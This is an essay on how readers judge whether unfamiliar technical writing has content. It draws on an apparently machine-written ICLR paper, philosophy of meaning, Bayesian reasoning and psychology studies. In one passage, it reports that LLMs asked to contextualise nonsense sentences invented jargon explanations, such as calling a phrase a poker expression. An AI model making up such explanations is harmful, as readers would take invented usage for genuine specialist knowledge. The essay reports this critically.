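# Judging whether unfamiliar technical writing says anything, and what AI-generated prose changes

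## What does it mean to say that a technical text has no content?

Specialists write mostly for one another, and outsiders often cannot follow them, usually because the text assumes training they don't have. Occasionally, though, the text has no content. Its terms sound right and its sentences are grammatical, but nobody, including the author, could say what it claims. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over how to define such language, and psychologists have measured how readily people find it meaningful. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have made the question practical because they produce competent-looking technical prose on almost any subject at very little cost.

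In autumn 2025, reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large deep learning conference, received a paper on zero-knowledge proofs that proposed a method called GaugeZKP. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A company could use one to show that an answer came from the model it advertises while keeping the model's internal numbers secret. *Is AI Writing Still Nonsense?* (2025), a blog essay about the episode, describes the paper as LLM-generated nonsense that still received several positive reviews.

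Another reviewer flagged the paper as "largely opaque" from the abstract onwards and gave two possible explanations. The writing might be so dense that only people in the exact subarea could read it, and the reviewer worked outside that subarea. Or heavy use of LLM tools might have produced text that "appears technically sophisticated but lacks genuine substance or coherence". The conference later rejected the paper for violating its guidelines.

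The rejection does not show which explanation was right. In November 2025 ICLR announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it, and papers containing false claims or invented references, but it did not list emptiness as a reason for rejection. According to a retrospective that ICLR published in March 2026, the organisers enforced the LLM rules on papers largely by looking for references to publications that do not exist. Anyone with a search engine can make this check without understanding the paper. The organisers rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without a full decision, for procedural and content violations of all kinds, and invented references account for only some of those rejections.

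The favourable reviews are weak evidence too. Emi (2025), writing for a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, ran that software on the conference's papers and reviews in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. It classed about a fifth of the reviews as wholly machine-written, and reviews with more machine-written text tended to give higher scores. So a good score need not mean that a person read the paper and thought it made sense. Papers with more machine-written text, however, received lower scores on average, which makes GaugeZKP's reception untypical.

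The essayist, who claims no knowledge of the field, compared two introductions. GaugeZKP's had the outward marks of good writing, such as plain language, italicised key terms and a paragraph headed "Key idea", but after several readings the essayist could not say what problem GaugeZKP was meant to solve. The introduction to a genuine paper on zero-knowledge proofs for LLMs was much easier to understand. It gave the essayist a fair idea of what the field was for and a rough idea of what the researchers had done. The essayist concluded that ignorance of the field was probably not what made GaugeZKP's introduction hard to understand.

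That is a sensible thing to try, but the paper's vocabulary shows why it needs care. "Gauge symmetries", the phrase on which the whole method rests, has a definite meaning, even though it looks like decoration borrowed from physics. Physicists speak of gauge invariance when a mathematical description is redundant, so that several descriptions stand for the same physical system. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) showed that the Transformer, the design behind most LLMs, has this kind of redundancy. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* proves exactly which changes to a model's internal numbers leave its behaviour unchanged. The principle is familiar from arithmetic, where doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product the same. GaugeZKP's introduction promises to rewrite a model in this way and to "certify exact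 functional equivalence" between the old version and the new. The paper could fail to do this, so the promise has some content whether or not the paper keeps it.

### Ways of being empty

A text has content if it commits its writer to a claim, and something would be different if that claim were false. A forecast of rain in Leeds tomorrow has content because a dry day would prove it wrong. An empty text reads as if it had content, but nobody, including its author, could state what that content is. A proof that only four living people can follow is therefore not empty, even if it looks empty to everyone else, because those few can state what it says.

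ICLR's rules give a workable answer to the question of who is committed to the claims in a machine-written paper. People who use an LLM are responsible for its output, so the commitments belong to whoever submits the paper. A more philosophical worry is that the text itself may have no meaning. The essayist holds that meaning arises only when a reader interprets a text, and discusses an example from the philosophical literature in which ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whom the essay quotes, think that the ants have said nothing, whereas a logic student who texts the same words has said something false, because it was Gödel who proved this. The essayist sees no difference in meaning, since both strings put the same thought into a reader's head.

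Who is right about the ants matters little to an outsider, meaning a reader without working knowledge of the field. Anyone who asserted that sentence would be making a definite claim, and would be wrong. Tea leaves can also prompt thoughts in a person who "reads" them, but they don't commit anyone to a claim. A text that works like tea leaves is empty in the sense used here, however much its readers get out of it.

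People call writing meaningless for several reasons, some much easier to spot than others. Any English speaker can see that "Bridge the under seldom of because" is not a sentence. A category mistake is grammatical but ascribes to a thing a property that things of its type cannot have, as in "The square root of seven is asleep." (Some philosophers would call that sentence false rather than meaningless.) Readers spot this mistake easily because they know what square roots are. In an unfamiliar field, they can't reliably judge whether a sentence is meaningful by how it sounds. Physicists say that quarks have colour and that some magnets are frustrated, and they mean something exact by both.

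Undefined terms give outsiders similar trouble. "The alloy has a coherence index of 0.8" has no content until someone explains how to measure a coherence index. But authors also leave out definitions that every first-year student in the field has learned, and an outsider can't tell from the text alone whether a missing definition is one of these.

Some sentences are true only in a trivial sense. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised the name "deepity" for these, and a stock example is "Love is just a word." This is trivially true of the word "love", but as a claim about love itself it is false, though it would be astonishing if it were true. A deepity has content on either reading, but it gives the impression of making a single claim that is both true and important when neither reading is both. A long paper can work the same way, by proving the trivial version in the middle and discussing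 the exciting version in the introduction and conclusion.

The hardest case, and the closest to what the ICLR reviewer suspected, is text that the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, called unclarifiable. Such text is obscure, and any seemingly successful attempt to clarify it produces something no longer recognisable as a version of what it said. Cohen's example is from Etienne Balibar's *The Philosophy of Marx*, which describes dialectic as a form of explanation adapted to "the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history". Cohen remarks that the sentence can sound pretty good when read quickly, and the remedy is to read it slowly.

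A text can also be unclear when each of its sentences is clear. Cohen points out that a reader may have no idea why a clear sentence appears where it does, or why one clear sentence should support the one next to it. This matters for machine-written text. In 2020 the essayist worked on annotating over a hundred articles by GPT-2, an early LLM, in which individual sentences went wrong. One described a police "marijuana alley" where customers could find sprayers and pagers. By 2025 nearly every sentence from a leading model made sense after the one before it. The essayist suggests that readers now have to look for any emptiness at the scale of the whole paper, because checking sentences one at a time would miss it.

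Cohen makes an exception for suggestive text. Good poetry may be unclarifiable too, but it can be worth interpreting in many ways, so he reserves the word "bullshit" for unclarifiable text without that virtue. The exception does little to help a technical paper, because readers of a cryptography paper that only stimulates thought still don't learn whether the proof system works.

A text can be false, unsupported or badly written and still have content. We can tell that "Copper is lighter than water" is false only because it has content. Cohen borrows from David Miller the remark that people now spend far more time thinking about sex than people did a century ago. Nobody has evidence for that, and perhaps nobody could get it, but we understand what it would mean for it to be false. "Non-exceedance of forty tonnes by vehicles shall be a condition of bridge traversal" is dreadful prose, but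 it states a useful rule about lorries. Cohen counts hopeless arguments and irretrievable speculation as further varieties of bullshit, but these faults are different from emptiness. The ICLR reviewer's two explanations, that a paper is over the reader's head or that it is empty, therefore leave out papers that are simply muddled, unsupported or false.

### The careless writer and the unclear text

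The best-known account of bullshit focuses on the speaker more than the words. Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, said its essence is "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, but a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and hides from his audience that he is trying neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still defective because of how it was made.

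Frankfurt's main example is mild. Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that has been run over. By her account, Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt takes the story at face value and concludes that Wittgenstein objected because she claimed to describe a quite specific feeling but took no interest in whether the description was accurate. Her remark had content, since she understood what it meant and it conveyed that she felt bad, but on this view it is still bullshit.

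Frankfurt is not entirely consistent about whether bullshit has content. He likens it to hot air, speech that is "empty, without substance or content", but two pages later he insists that it need not be false. This suggests that it can be true, which speech with no content cannot be. His considered view must be that bullshit is marked by indifference to truth, because he also says that a deficiency of meaning is not what sets bull apart.

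Cohen began by collecting counter-examples to Frankfurt's account of bullshit, but came to think they were studying different things. Frankfurt defines bullshit by the activity of producing it and finds it mainly in everyday life, whereas Cohen studies an academic kind defined by a property of the text. An honest person can read something unclarifiable, believe it and pass it on in good faith. Cohen calls a sentence by Balibar a paradigm of bullshit, yet says he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. He also quotes a plausible explanation from Michael Otsuka, who says that many academics, perhaps especially graduate students, aim at profundity. Writing unclearly lets them safely believe they have achieved it, because it hides a lack of profundity that even they would see if they wrote clearly.

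A statement can also be clear but made without concern for its truth, as Pascal's dog shows. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, gives Deepak Chopra as an example of someone who may care deeply whether what he says is true, and Donald Trump as an example of someone whose bullshit can be quite clear. The writer sees no need to choose between the two definitions, and Cohen himself thought there was more than one kind of bullshit.

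Cohen's account is the relevant one for the question of content. Frankfurt's depends on a state of mind that a reader cannot inspect, and Cohen gives that as one reason for criticising the product, "which is visible", rather than the process. The ICLR reviewer's second explanation combined a guess about process (the authors relied on an LLM) with a guess about product (the result lacked substance). Proving the first would not prove the second, since even a careless person using an LLM may submit something true and clear. It is also possible to write like Balibar while being scrupulous and working alone.

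A weakness in Cohen's account is that he declined to say what "clear" means and doubted that anyone could do so in an illuminating way. Frankfurt replied, according to Prospect magazine, that this exposed Cohen to his own criticism. It is also unsettled how much unclarity a text needs, and how consistent the unclarity must be, before the text qualifies. Cohen had already conceded that people with different background beliefs will apply different standards of clarity, and added that some of them might be wrong. That seems right as far as it goes, since a concept can have borderline cases and still have clear ones. But it gives an outsider no way to tell who is wrong, and it leaves open whether anyone can ever establish that a text is unclarifiable.

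### Two mistakes, and how sure to be

An outsider can misjudge a text in two ways. False acceptance is crediting an empty text with content, and false dismissal is calling a text empty when it has content. If the GaugeZKP paper was empty, any reviewer who praised its ideas made a false acceptance. If it was only obscure or wrong, those who called it nonsense made a false dismissal.

A reader can avoid accepting empty texts by rejecting everything he cannot follow, but he will then reject most of modern mathematics too. If he gives every obscure author the benefit of the doubt, he will never dismiss one unjustly, but he can be fooled by anyone. Becoming more or less suspicious only trades one mistake for the other, so he needs better evidence to make fewer of both.

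An outsider's confidence in a verdict can also be badly off, even when the verdict is correct. Two outsiders may both think a paper is empty, one with 60 per cent confidence and the other with 99, and the second will behave very differently, saying so in public or no longer reading the author. The confidence problem is that outsiders struggle to know how sure to be that a text is empty and not just too hard for them.

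Probability theory has a convenient tool for this. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes's rule says that the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence equals its probability before, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Write that down for two rival hypotheses, divide one line by the other, and the overall probability cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

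odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose you wonder whether your neighbours are on holiday. They are away about one week in five, so the odds start at 1 to 4. You see several days' post sticking out of the letterbox, which happens in 60 per cent of the weeks when they are away and 5 per cent of the weeks when they are at home. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. Multiplying the odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 per cent. Then you notice that their lights are off at noon. You would expect this if they were away, but if it happens in 95 per cent of the weeks when they are away and 90 per cent of the weeks when they are at home, the ratio is only about 1.06, and the odds rise from 3 to 1 to roughly 3.2 to 1.

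Being unable to follow a paper is often only weak evidence that it has no content. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider fails to follow 98 of every 100 empty papers and 95 of every 100 specialist papers that do have content. Failing to follow the next paper then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, so it should barely change that reader's opinion of whether the paper is empty, however baffled they feel.

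The essayist tried to get better evidence by comparing the paper with a genuine one. If an outsider can follow the introductions of seven in ten genuine papers in an area, then getting lost in this introduction favors the paper being empty by a ratio of 98 to 30, or a little over 3. That is useful evidence, but one genuine paper is little basis for the seven-in-ten figure, and the essayist already knew which of the two papers was under suspicion. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If one submission in a hundred were empty, this ratio would move the odds of emptiness from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 30, and the paper would still very probably have content.

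## Why is it harder to show that a text says nothing than that it says something?

One good paraphrase shows that a text has content. For example, GaugeZKP claims to rewrite a model without changing its behaviour, and a reader who can restate that claim has shown that the paper isn't wholly empty. To show that a text has no content, a reader must rule out every such paraphrase, including those that only someone with more training or patience would find.

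The same difference arises whenever one person says that something exists and another says that it doesn't. Someone who says there is a wasp in the house can prove it by pointing to the wasp, but someone who says there isn't one can only report having looked, and that report is only as reliable as the search. A minute is long enough to search a bare tiled bathroom but not a loft full of old boxes, where the searcher would probably see no wasp even if one were there.

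The same applies to failed attempts at paraphrase. Suppose nine readers can't paraphrase a proof, but a tenth restates the argument so clearly that the other nine can check it. The nine failures then stop counting as evidence that the proof is empty, because its difficulty explains them, and even ninety more failures would not undo the tenth reader's success.

Some negatives can be proved. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, and a compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) can show that a line of code breaks the rules of its language. But nobody has a complete list of the possible paraphrases of a paragraph of ordinary technical prose. The case that it says nothing therefore usually rests on failed attempts to paraphrase it, and we have to ask how likely each attempt was to succeed if the paragraph did say something.

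### How much a failed attempt counts

In an invented example, an expert (someone with working knowledge of the field) can't follow 10 per cent of texts with content and 90 per cent of empty ones, and sees meaning that isn't there in the other 10 per cent of empty texts. An outsider can't follow 90 per cent of texts with content and 98 per cent of empty ones. Before reading a text, each thinks it is as likely to be empty as not.

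If the expert fails to follow the text, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9. Even odds become 9 to 1, so the probability that the text is empty rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If the outsider fails, the ratio is 98 divided by 90, or about 1.09, and the probability rises from 50 to about 52 per cent. The expert's failure is therefore much stronger evidence that the text is empty, even though the two readers may feel equally baffled.

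| Reader | Fails on texts with content | Fails on empty texts | Probability of emptiness after failing | Probability of emptiness after seeming to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Outsider | 90% | 98% | 52% | 17% |

The last column shows that an outsider's success can be informative even when the same outsider's failure is not. In these figures, an outsider seems to follow 10 per cent of texts with content and only 2 per cent of empty ones, so a success favours content by 5 to 1. This depends on outsiders seldom imagining that they have followed an empty text. If they imagined it for 10 per cent of empty texts, neither their successes nor their failures would be evidence.

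Many outsiders can't easily make up for one expert, because they all lack the same training and so tend to fail for the same reason. If their failures were independent of one another, about 26 outsiders would be enough to reach a ratio of 9. But if a hundred people who know no Hungarian can't understand a Hungarian letter, that is hardly better evidence that the letter is gibberish than if one of them can't.

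The starting odds matter for experts too. If only one text in a hundred is empty, an expert's failure to understand a text raises the probability that it is empty to only about 8 per cent. Real reviewers, including the one who found GaugeZKP opaque, often fall somewhere between the expert and the outsider, and it is hard to estimate how often they should expect to fail to understand a text.

### The search for a general test

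A general test for meaninglessness would let readers skip the search for paraphrases. In the 1920s and 1930s the philosophers of the Vienna Circle, who wanted philosophy to be as disciplined as science, thought they had one. Their verification principle held, roughly, that a sentence about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. They exempted logic and mathematics, whose truths they thought depended only on the meanings of the terms.

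Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, gave an example in "The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language" (1932). Someone invents the word "teavy" and says that some things are teavy and others are not. When asked how to tell which are which, he replies that teavy things have no observable signs and that people can never know. Carnap says that the word then has no meaning. If the inventor insists that he means something by it, we learn only that he associates images or feelings with it.

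A. J. Ayer popularized the principle among English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). His example of nonsense, taken from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, was that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer could not think of any observation that would help determine whether this was true.

Philosophers ran into trouble when they tried to state the principle exactly. Carl Hempel collected the difficulties in "Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning" (1950). Suppose a sentence has meaning only if a finite number of observations could prove it true. Then "All copper conducts electricity" is meaningless, because there is always another piece of copper to test, and most laws of nature are meaningless for the same reason. Suppose instead that a sentence has meaning only if observations could prove it false. Then "There is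 a talking fish somewhere in the universe" is meaningless, because no finite search could rule the fish out. Its denial, "There are no talking fish anywhere", has meaning because one talking fish would refute it, and it is very odd for a sentence to be meaningless when its denial is meaningful.

Ayer had set a weaker requirement, under which a sentence qualifies if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply by themselves. This lets in too much, including sentences like "The Absolute is lazy." Combined with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this wall is white," that sentence implies that the wall is white, which the premise alone does not imply. Ayer acknowledged the problem in his second edition and proposed a more complicated rule, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that, on quite weak assumptions, the new rule would admit either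 the sentence or its denial, whatever the sentence was.

Two of the difficulties bear directly on technical papers. The first is that a text can mix sense and nonsense. "It is raining or the Absolute is lazy" would pass a test of provability, because rain is enough to make it true. If a text can pass a test because one part is sound, we learn little about the rest, and a long paper can easily contain a meaningful theorem surrounded by empty discussion. The second is that theoretical terms depend on other statements for their meaning. A sentence about electrons usually implies nothing observable until we add a good deal of physics and some facts about the apparatus. Hempel concluded that we have to assess meaning across a whole system of statements. An outsider who has only a page of that system may find no consequences in it, although a physicist would find plenty.

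It is still useful to ask what would be different if a claim were false. The definition of content used here relies on this question but does not require the difference to be observable. If a theorem about whole numbers were false, for instance, it would fail for some number. A clear answer shows that a claim has content, but the lack of an answer shows little unless the person asked should have had one. Carnap's example is convincing partly because he asks the inventor of "teavy", who should know if anyone does.

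### How context can supply the sense

A reader can have all the knowledge a text requires and still fail to follow it. In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a recording that described washing clothes without naming the task. The speaker called the procedure "actually quite simple" and explained that you first "arrange things into different groups", that you may have to go elsewhere "due to lack of facilities", and that it is better to do too few things at once than too many. Every sentence is ordinary English, but it is hard to tell what any of them is about unless you already know the topic.

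According to InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a teaching page for psychology students, the experiment had 52 participants. Eighteen learned the topic before they heard the recorded passage, 17 learned it afterwards, and 17 never learned it. All of them rated how well they had understood the passage from 1 to 7, then wrote down as much as they could remember. Two judges scored what they wrote against a list of 18 ideas that the experimenters had drawn up in advance.

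Bransford and Johnson reported that people who knew the topic beforehand gave an average comprehension rating of 4.5, against 2.3 for those who never learned it. The first group also remembered about twice as many ideas, 5.8 against 2.8. People who learned the topic afterwards did no better than those who never learned it, with an average rating of 2.1 and 2.7 ideas remembered.

Presumably nearly everyone in the room knew how to do laundry and lacked only a short phrase telling them to use that knowledge. Likewise, the expertise of the expert in the worked figures raises the chance of following a text only if the expert can tell what the text is about. A specialist who opens a paper in the middle, or misses the one sentence that sets up the problem, may do little better than an outsider. The result shows that competent people can get very little from a text that has plenty of content. It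 does not show how often real papers cause the same trouble, because the experimenters wrote their passage to be baffling and played it only once.

The laundry passage made sense all along, and knowing its topic would have helped listeners understand it. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, studied sentences that had no original context. They randomly selected 40 sentences from each of five collections that researchers had compiled as examples of the implausible, the impossible or the nonsensical. Typical examples are "Every pie knows Eva" and "The date was a bus". They then asked two small LLMs, Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to describe a situation in which each sentence would make sense.

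Sixteen online workers rated the sentences from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), first alone and then with one of the invented contexts. The average rating rose from 3.87 to 5.33 with Phi's contexts and from 3.85 to 5.38 with Llama's. Two raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 when they saw it alone. It reached a 6 both with a context from Llama in which flashes of lightning made the objects in a portrait appear to run and with a fantasy from Phi about storms that bring objects to life. Neither model's contexts made sense of some sentences, such as "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall."

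Many of the sentences made sense without any context. Both raters gave the top score to 36 per cent of those from one collection, including "An entangled mammal plays", which its compilers had classed as impossible. Across all five collections, the ratings without context were spread almost evenly over the scale. Olsen and Padó say in their abstract that only a few of the sentences are properly nonsensical, but later they put the purely nonsensical share at 45.5 per cent without a context and 24.5 per cent with one. They do not explain how they counted. These can hardly be shares of all the ratings, since raters very seldom gave a sentence in context the lowest score. They may be the shares of sentences that got the lowest score from at least one rater. If so, many of the "purely nonsensical" sentences made some sense to another rater.

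The ratings are noisy. Agreement between raters was only 0.16, on a measure where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters also never saw an irrelevant context for comparison, so their ratings may have risen partly because they assumed that an explanation must have explained something. That assumption alone probably doesn't account for an average gain of about a point and a half on a seven-point scale, but the exact size of the gain is unreliable.

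The two LLMs also rated the sentences, and they gave lower scores than people did when the sentences appeared without context. Llama's most common score was 1 and Phi's was 2, even though both models could generate situations that made most of the same sentences more sensible to human raters. Olsen and Padó suggest that the human raters, who kept switching between sentences with and without context, had started imagining contexts for the bare ones. If so, the models gave many of their low scores because they hadn't generated a context, although they were able to.

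Some of the invented contexts should worry anyone who asks an LLM to explain an obscure phrase. In 24 cases, a model said the sentence was jargon. One model, for example, explained "Small bush wins no more" as a poker expression. For many of these phrases, Olsen and Padó could find no example of the supposed usage online. The models had made up explanations that looked like the missing specialist knowledge. An outsider who received such an explanation for a sentence in a real paper might mistake it for the one good paraphrase that proves the sentence says something.

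### Meaning found in random sentences

So a paraphrase has to meet some standard before it counts, and a dispute between psychologists shows why the standard is hard to set. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) describes asking participants to rate the profundity of grammatical sentences made from randomly arranged buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Many participants found at least some profundity in them.

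Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that the psychologists had decided in advance that such sentences were bullshit, purely because a computer had put them together. He read the one about wholeness to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than ten years. She found it interesting, asked who had said it, and kept thinking about it after he told her. In Dalton's Buddhist interpretation, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quieten them. He reports that contemplating the sentence had this effect on him.

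Dalton could find no meaning in one of the sentences, about a "high-frequency blossoming of interconnectedness" that would give people access to "the quantum soup itself", and he allows that the statements may be bullshit after all. But he thinks readers who can't see a meaning at once too readily conclude that there is none, when some sentences need minutes or even months of thought. He compares them to Zen koans, riddles such as the one about the sound of one hand clapping, which are supposed to change how a person thinks without making literal sense.

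In their reply, *It's still bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) accept that someone can find meaning in almost any statement. They assumed this in their study, where they expected people to rate random sentences as profound. But they follow Frankfurt in defining bullshit by how it is produced, in this case without concern for truth, so on their view no reader's interpretation can change whether a statement is bullshit.

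They also tested a prediction they thought followed from Dalton's argument. If people rate these statements highly because they have thought carefully about them and found real meaning, the effect should be clearest for the sentences that are easiest to interpret. The psychologists returned to the data from 187 participants and compared the five random statements rated most profound with the five rated least profound. People who did better on a set of reasoning problems tended to give lower ratings to both groups, and the tendency was stronger for the statements rated most profound (a correlation of −0.36, against −0.23). This is evidence against the idea that good reasoners were finding meaning that others missed. It doesn't show that Dalton's own interpretation is wrong, because a correlation across 187 people provides very little evidence about whether a careful reader can find meaning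 in a particular sentence.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Pennycook and colleagues can reasonably use Frankfurt's definition, but it doesn't settle whether a sentence has content. Dalton shows that a random sentence can lead a reader to a thought that has content. For example, the claim that contemplating wholeness calms the mind could be false, and someone could test it.

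But that claim comes from Dalton. A program assembled the sentence, so nobody was claiming anything with it, and the words do little to support his interpretation over others. A physicist might take "phenomena" to mean observable events and "infinite" to mean endless in number, and arrive at a thought that has nothing to do with meditation. A good paraphrase is one that the text supports better than it supports rival claims, given its context and its field's normal use of words.

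Agreement among readers about what a text means is limited evidence that it says something, because people can agree in their reactions to a phrase that makes no claim. Hu, Sosa and Ullman, in *Making Sense of Nonsense*, asked 66 people to rank fifteen phrases by how likely the events were to happen, taking the words literally. At least three quarters of the participants in an earlier study had classed each phrase as nonsense. People still tended to agree that, for example, "docking a boat using a lesson" was more likely than "growing flowers inside a sneeze". When the researchers split the group in half at random, the average rankings of the two halves correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.16 for another group's rankings of phrases made of invented words, such as "hilcing a gnafth with a drolce". The agreement seems to come from what people know about boats, lessons and sneezes. Two readers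 with the same background, such as Dalton and his friend, could agree about a random sentence for similar reasons.

The random statements are also a rare case where we can be confident that a text says nothing without trying to paraphrase it, because we know how they were produced. Nobody meant anything by them, so readers had no meaning to miss. LLMs, however, do not pick words at random and may be writing up a real result.

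### Who has to prove what

A reader seldom needs to prove that a text is empty. Declining to believe a paper takes much less evidence than believing that it is false or has no content. An outsider who can't work out what a paper claims can say so and stop there. On the invented figures, this person should think the paper is about 52 per cent likely to be empty, which is a poor basis for a public accusation but a good enough reason not to cite the paper.

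Editors and reviewers are in a similar position. A journal exists to publish papers whose authors have made a case for something, so a competent reviewer who cannot find the case has a reason to recommend against publication, even if the text contains one. It is also fair to leave the clarifying to the authors. If they meant something, they can usually restate it in an afternoon, whereas a reviewer might spend weeks trying interpretations and still not know whether to try another. Rejecting a paper for this reason is not a false dismissal, because the reviewer has said only that they could not identify the main claim. They usually can't vouch for the stronger statement that the paper has none.

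Authors only have to be clear to readers with the training their work assumes, though. A cryptographer, for example, doesn't have to make a proof clear to everyone. A reviewer who lacks the training should tell the editor and let somebody else judge the paper. Otherwise a journal could reject excellent work just because it chose the wrong reviewers, even if none of them said anything untrue.

Anyone who goes further and says that a paper has no content is making a claim and needs some evidence for it. How strong that evidence should be depends on what they want to do. Skipping an article does its author almost no harm, but a charge of writing nonsense can damage a career, so the person who makes it should at least be able to say why a competent reader would have found the content if it were there. Declining to believe a paper can also do harm. Most patients could not follow the trial report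 for a drug they have been prescribed, but they would be wrong to stop taking the drug for that reason when people who can follow the report have checked it.

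## Why do readers assume that a text they cannot follow makes sense?

People can hardly begin to understand a sentence without assuming that someone meant something by it. They seldom notice this assumption because it works so well in ordinary conversation, and they also apply it to texts where it may be wrong.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the habit in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). A motorist standing beside a car says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply doesn't mention petrol, but the motorist assumes that the passer-by is trying to help, and concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell. People expect one another's remarks to serve the purpose of the conversation, which normally means being truthful, relevant, clear and informative enough. Grice called this expectation the cooperative principle.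 When a remark seems to fall short, listeners first look for an interpretation that meets the expectation.

Donald Davidson, another philosopher, argued that we cannot do without such an assumption. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he imagines a companion who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands.) If the companion can see the boat clearly, he is more likely to be using the word "yawl" differently from you than to have mistaken one boat for the other. You could never work out what he means unless you assumed that most of his beliefs about the scene were true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

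Even if both arguments are right, any one sentence or paragraph could still be meaningless, because Grice was describing people who are actually talking to each other, and Davidson's point is about a speaker's beliefs as a whole.

### Blaming the text or oneself

Readers who look for meaning in a text and find none can blame the text or themselves. In conversation they could ask the speaker to explain, but when they read a difficult article alone, they have to decide without help.

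Pennycook and colleagues expected good reasoners to be more likely to suspect that a statement might be defective when they could not find a meaning in it. They also suggested that everyone may lean towards acceptance at first. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had found that people with overloaded attention tended to believe information even when the experimenters had labelled it false. Gilbert proposed that we believe a claim in the course of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The claims he tested all meant something, however, so it is only a guess that readers accept meaningless ones in the same way.

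When readers cannot follow a text, their opinion of its source often determines whether they assume it makes sense. The same baffling sentence looks like a mistake if a stranger posted it, but like a difficult idea if a Nobel laureate wrote it. An outsider's confusion is weak evidence that a text is meaningless, so the reader's judgment depends mostly on expectations based on who wrote the text and where it appeared.

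### The guru effect

Readers who trust an author can take obscurity as a sign of depth. In *The Guru Effect*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010) tried to explain why readers of intellectual gurus too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

We can accept a claim for internal reasons, because we follow the argument for it, or for external reasons, because we trust whoever makes it. Most people who believe that the Sun is over four billion years old have only external reasons. Readers who trust an author in this way expect a hard passage to be worth the effort, and they may suspect that the idea is too deep for plain words. So they look for an interpretation worthy of the author. If they find one, the author seems wise. Even if they don't, the author's reputation doesn't suffer, because the author just seems to be beyond them.

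This reasoning can be free of mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an admirer thinks a fifth of an author's texts are deep, the rest are ordinary and none is empty. The admirer expects to get lost in 90 per cent of the deep texts and 60 per cent of the ordinary ones. Getting lost then raises the probability that a text is deep from 20 per cent to about 27. A more suspicious reader agrees about the deep texts but thinks that another fifth are empty, and expects to get lost in 98 per cent of those. For this reader, getting lost raises the probability that a text is deep to only 24 per cent, and the probability that it is empty from 20 per cent to 27. Both calculate correctly, but the admirer takes obscurity purely as a sign of depth because he ruled out emptiness before reading.

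Sperber argues that the effect can reinforce itself as it spreads among readers, until they value an author far more than the texts warrant. When one admirer shares an ingenious interpretation, others take it as evidence that the passage was rich enough to reward the effort. An admirer who finds nothing, but knows that clever people have found a great deal, has another reason to blame himself. Even conflicting interpretations can help the author, because they suggest that the text contains more than any one reader can take in.

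Each admirer treats the others as independent witnesses, even though they influence one another. If ten people join a queue outside a restaurant because they saw a queue, an eleventh has very little evidence that the food is good. People who give up on an author also tend to stop writing about him, so most of the published commentary comes from those who found meaning in his work.

In *How Science Can Learn From Writing That Is "Not Even Wrong"* (2015), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies offers two conjectures about why readers become attached to such interpretations. People may value an idea more when they had to come up with it themselves, and they tend to settle on a meaning they already agree with. Readers would then find an obscure book unusually pleasing, because they would see their own opinions in it and credit them to a great thinker.

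But Davies also defends obscure writing for the ideas it can inspire. Jean Piaget, who more or less founded developmental psychology, took many of his starting ideas from Immanuel Kant, whose prose is notoriously hard to read. Psychology would have lost something if Piaget had dismissed Kant as empty. Davies admits that nobody can tell whether Kant succeeded because of his difficult style or in spite of it.

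### How profound do random statements seem?

Pennycook and colleagues asked readers to rate statements that were not attributed to any guru. In the first of four studies, 279 undergraduates rated ten randomly generated statements from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27 per cent of the students gave an average rating above 3, and only 18 per cent gave one below 2.

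The other three studies used paid online workers in the United States. In one, 187 people also rated real posts by Deepak Chopra, which the psychologists had chosen for their vagueness. The posts averaged 2.8 and the random statements 2.5. People who rated one set highly usually rated the other highly too (a correlation of 0.88).

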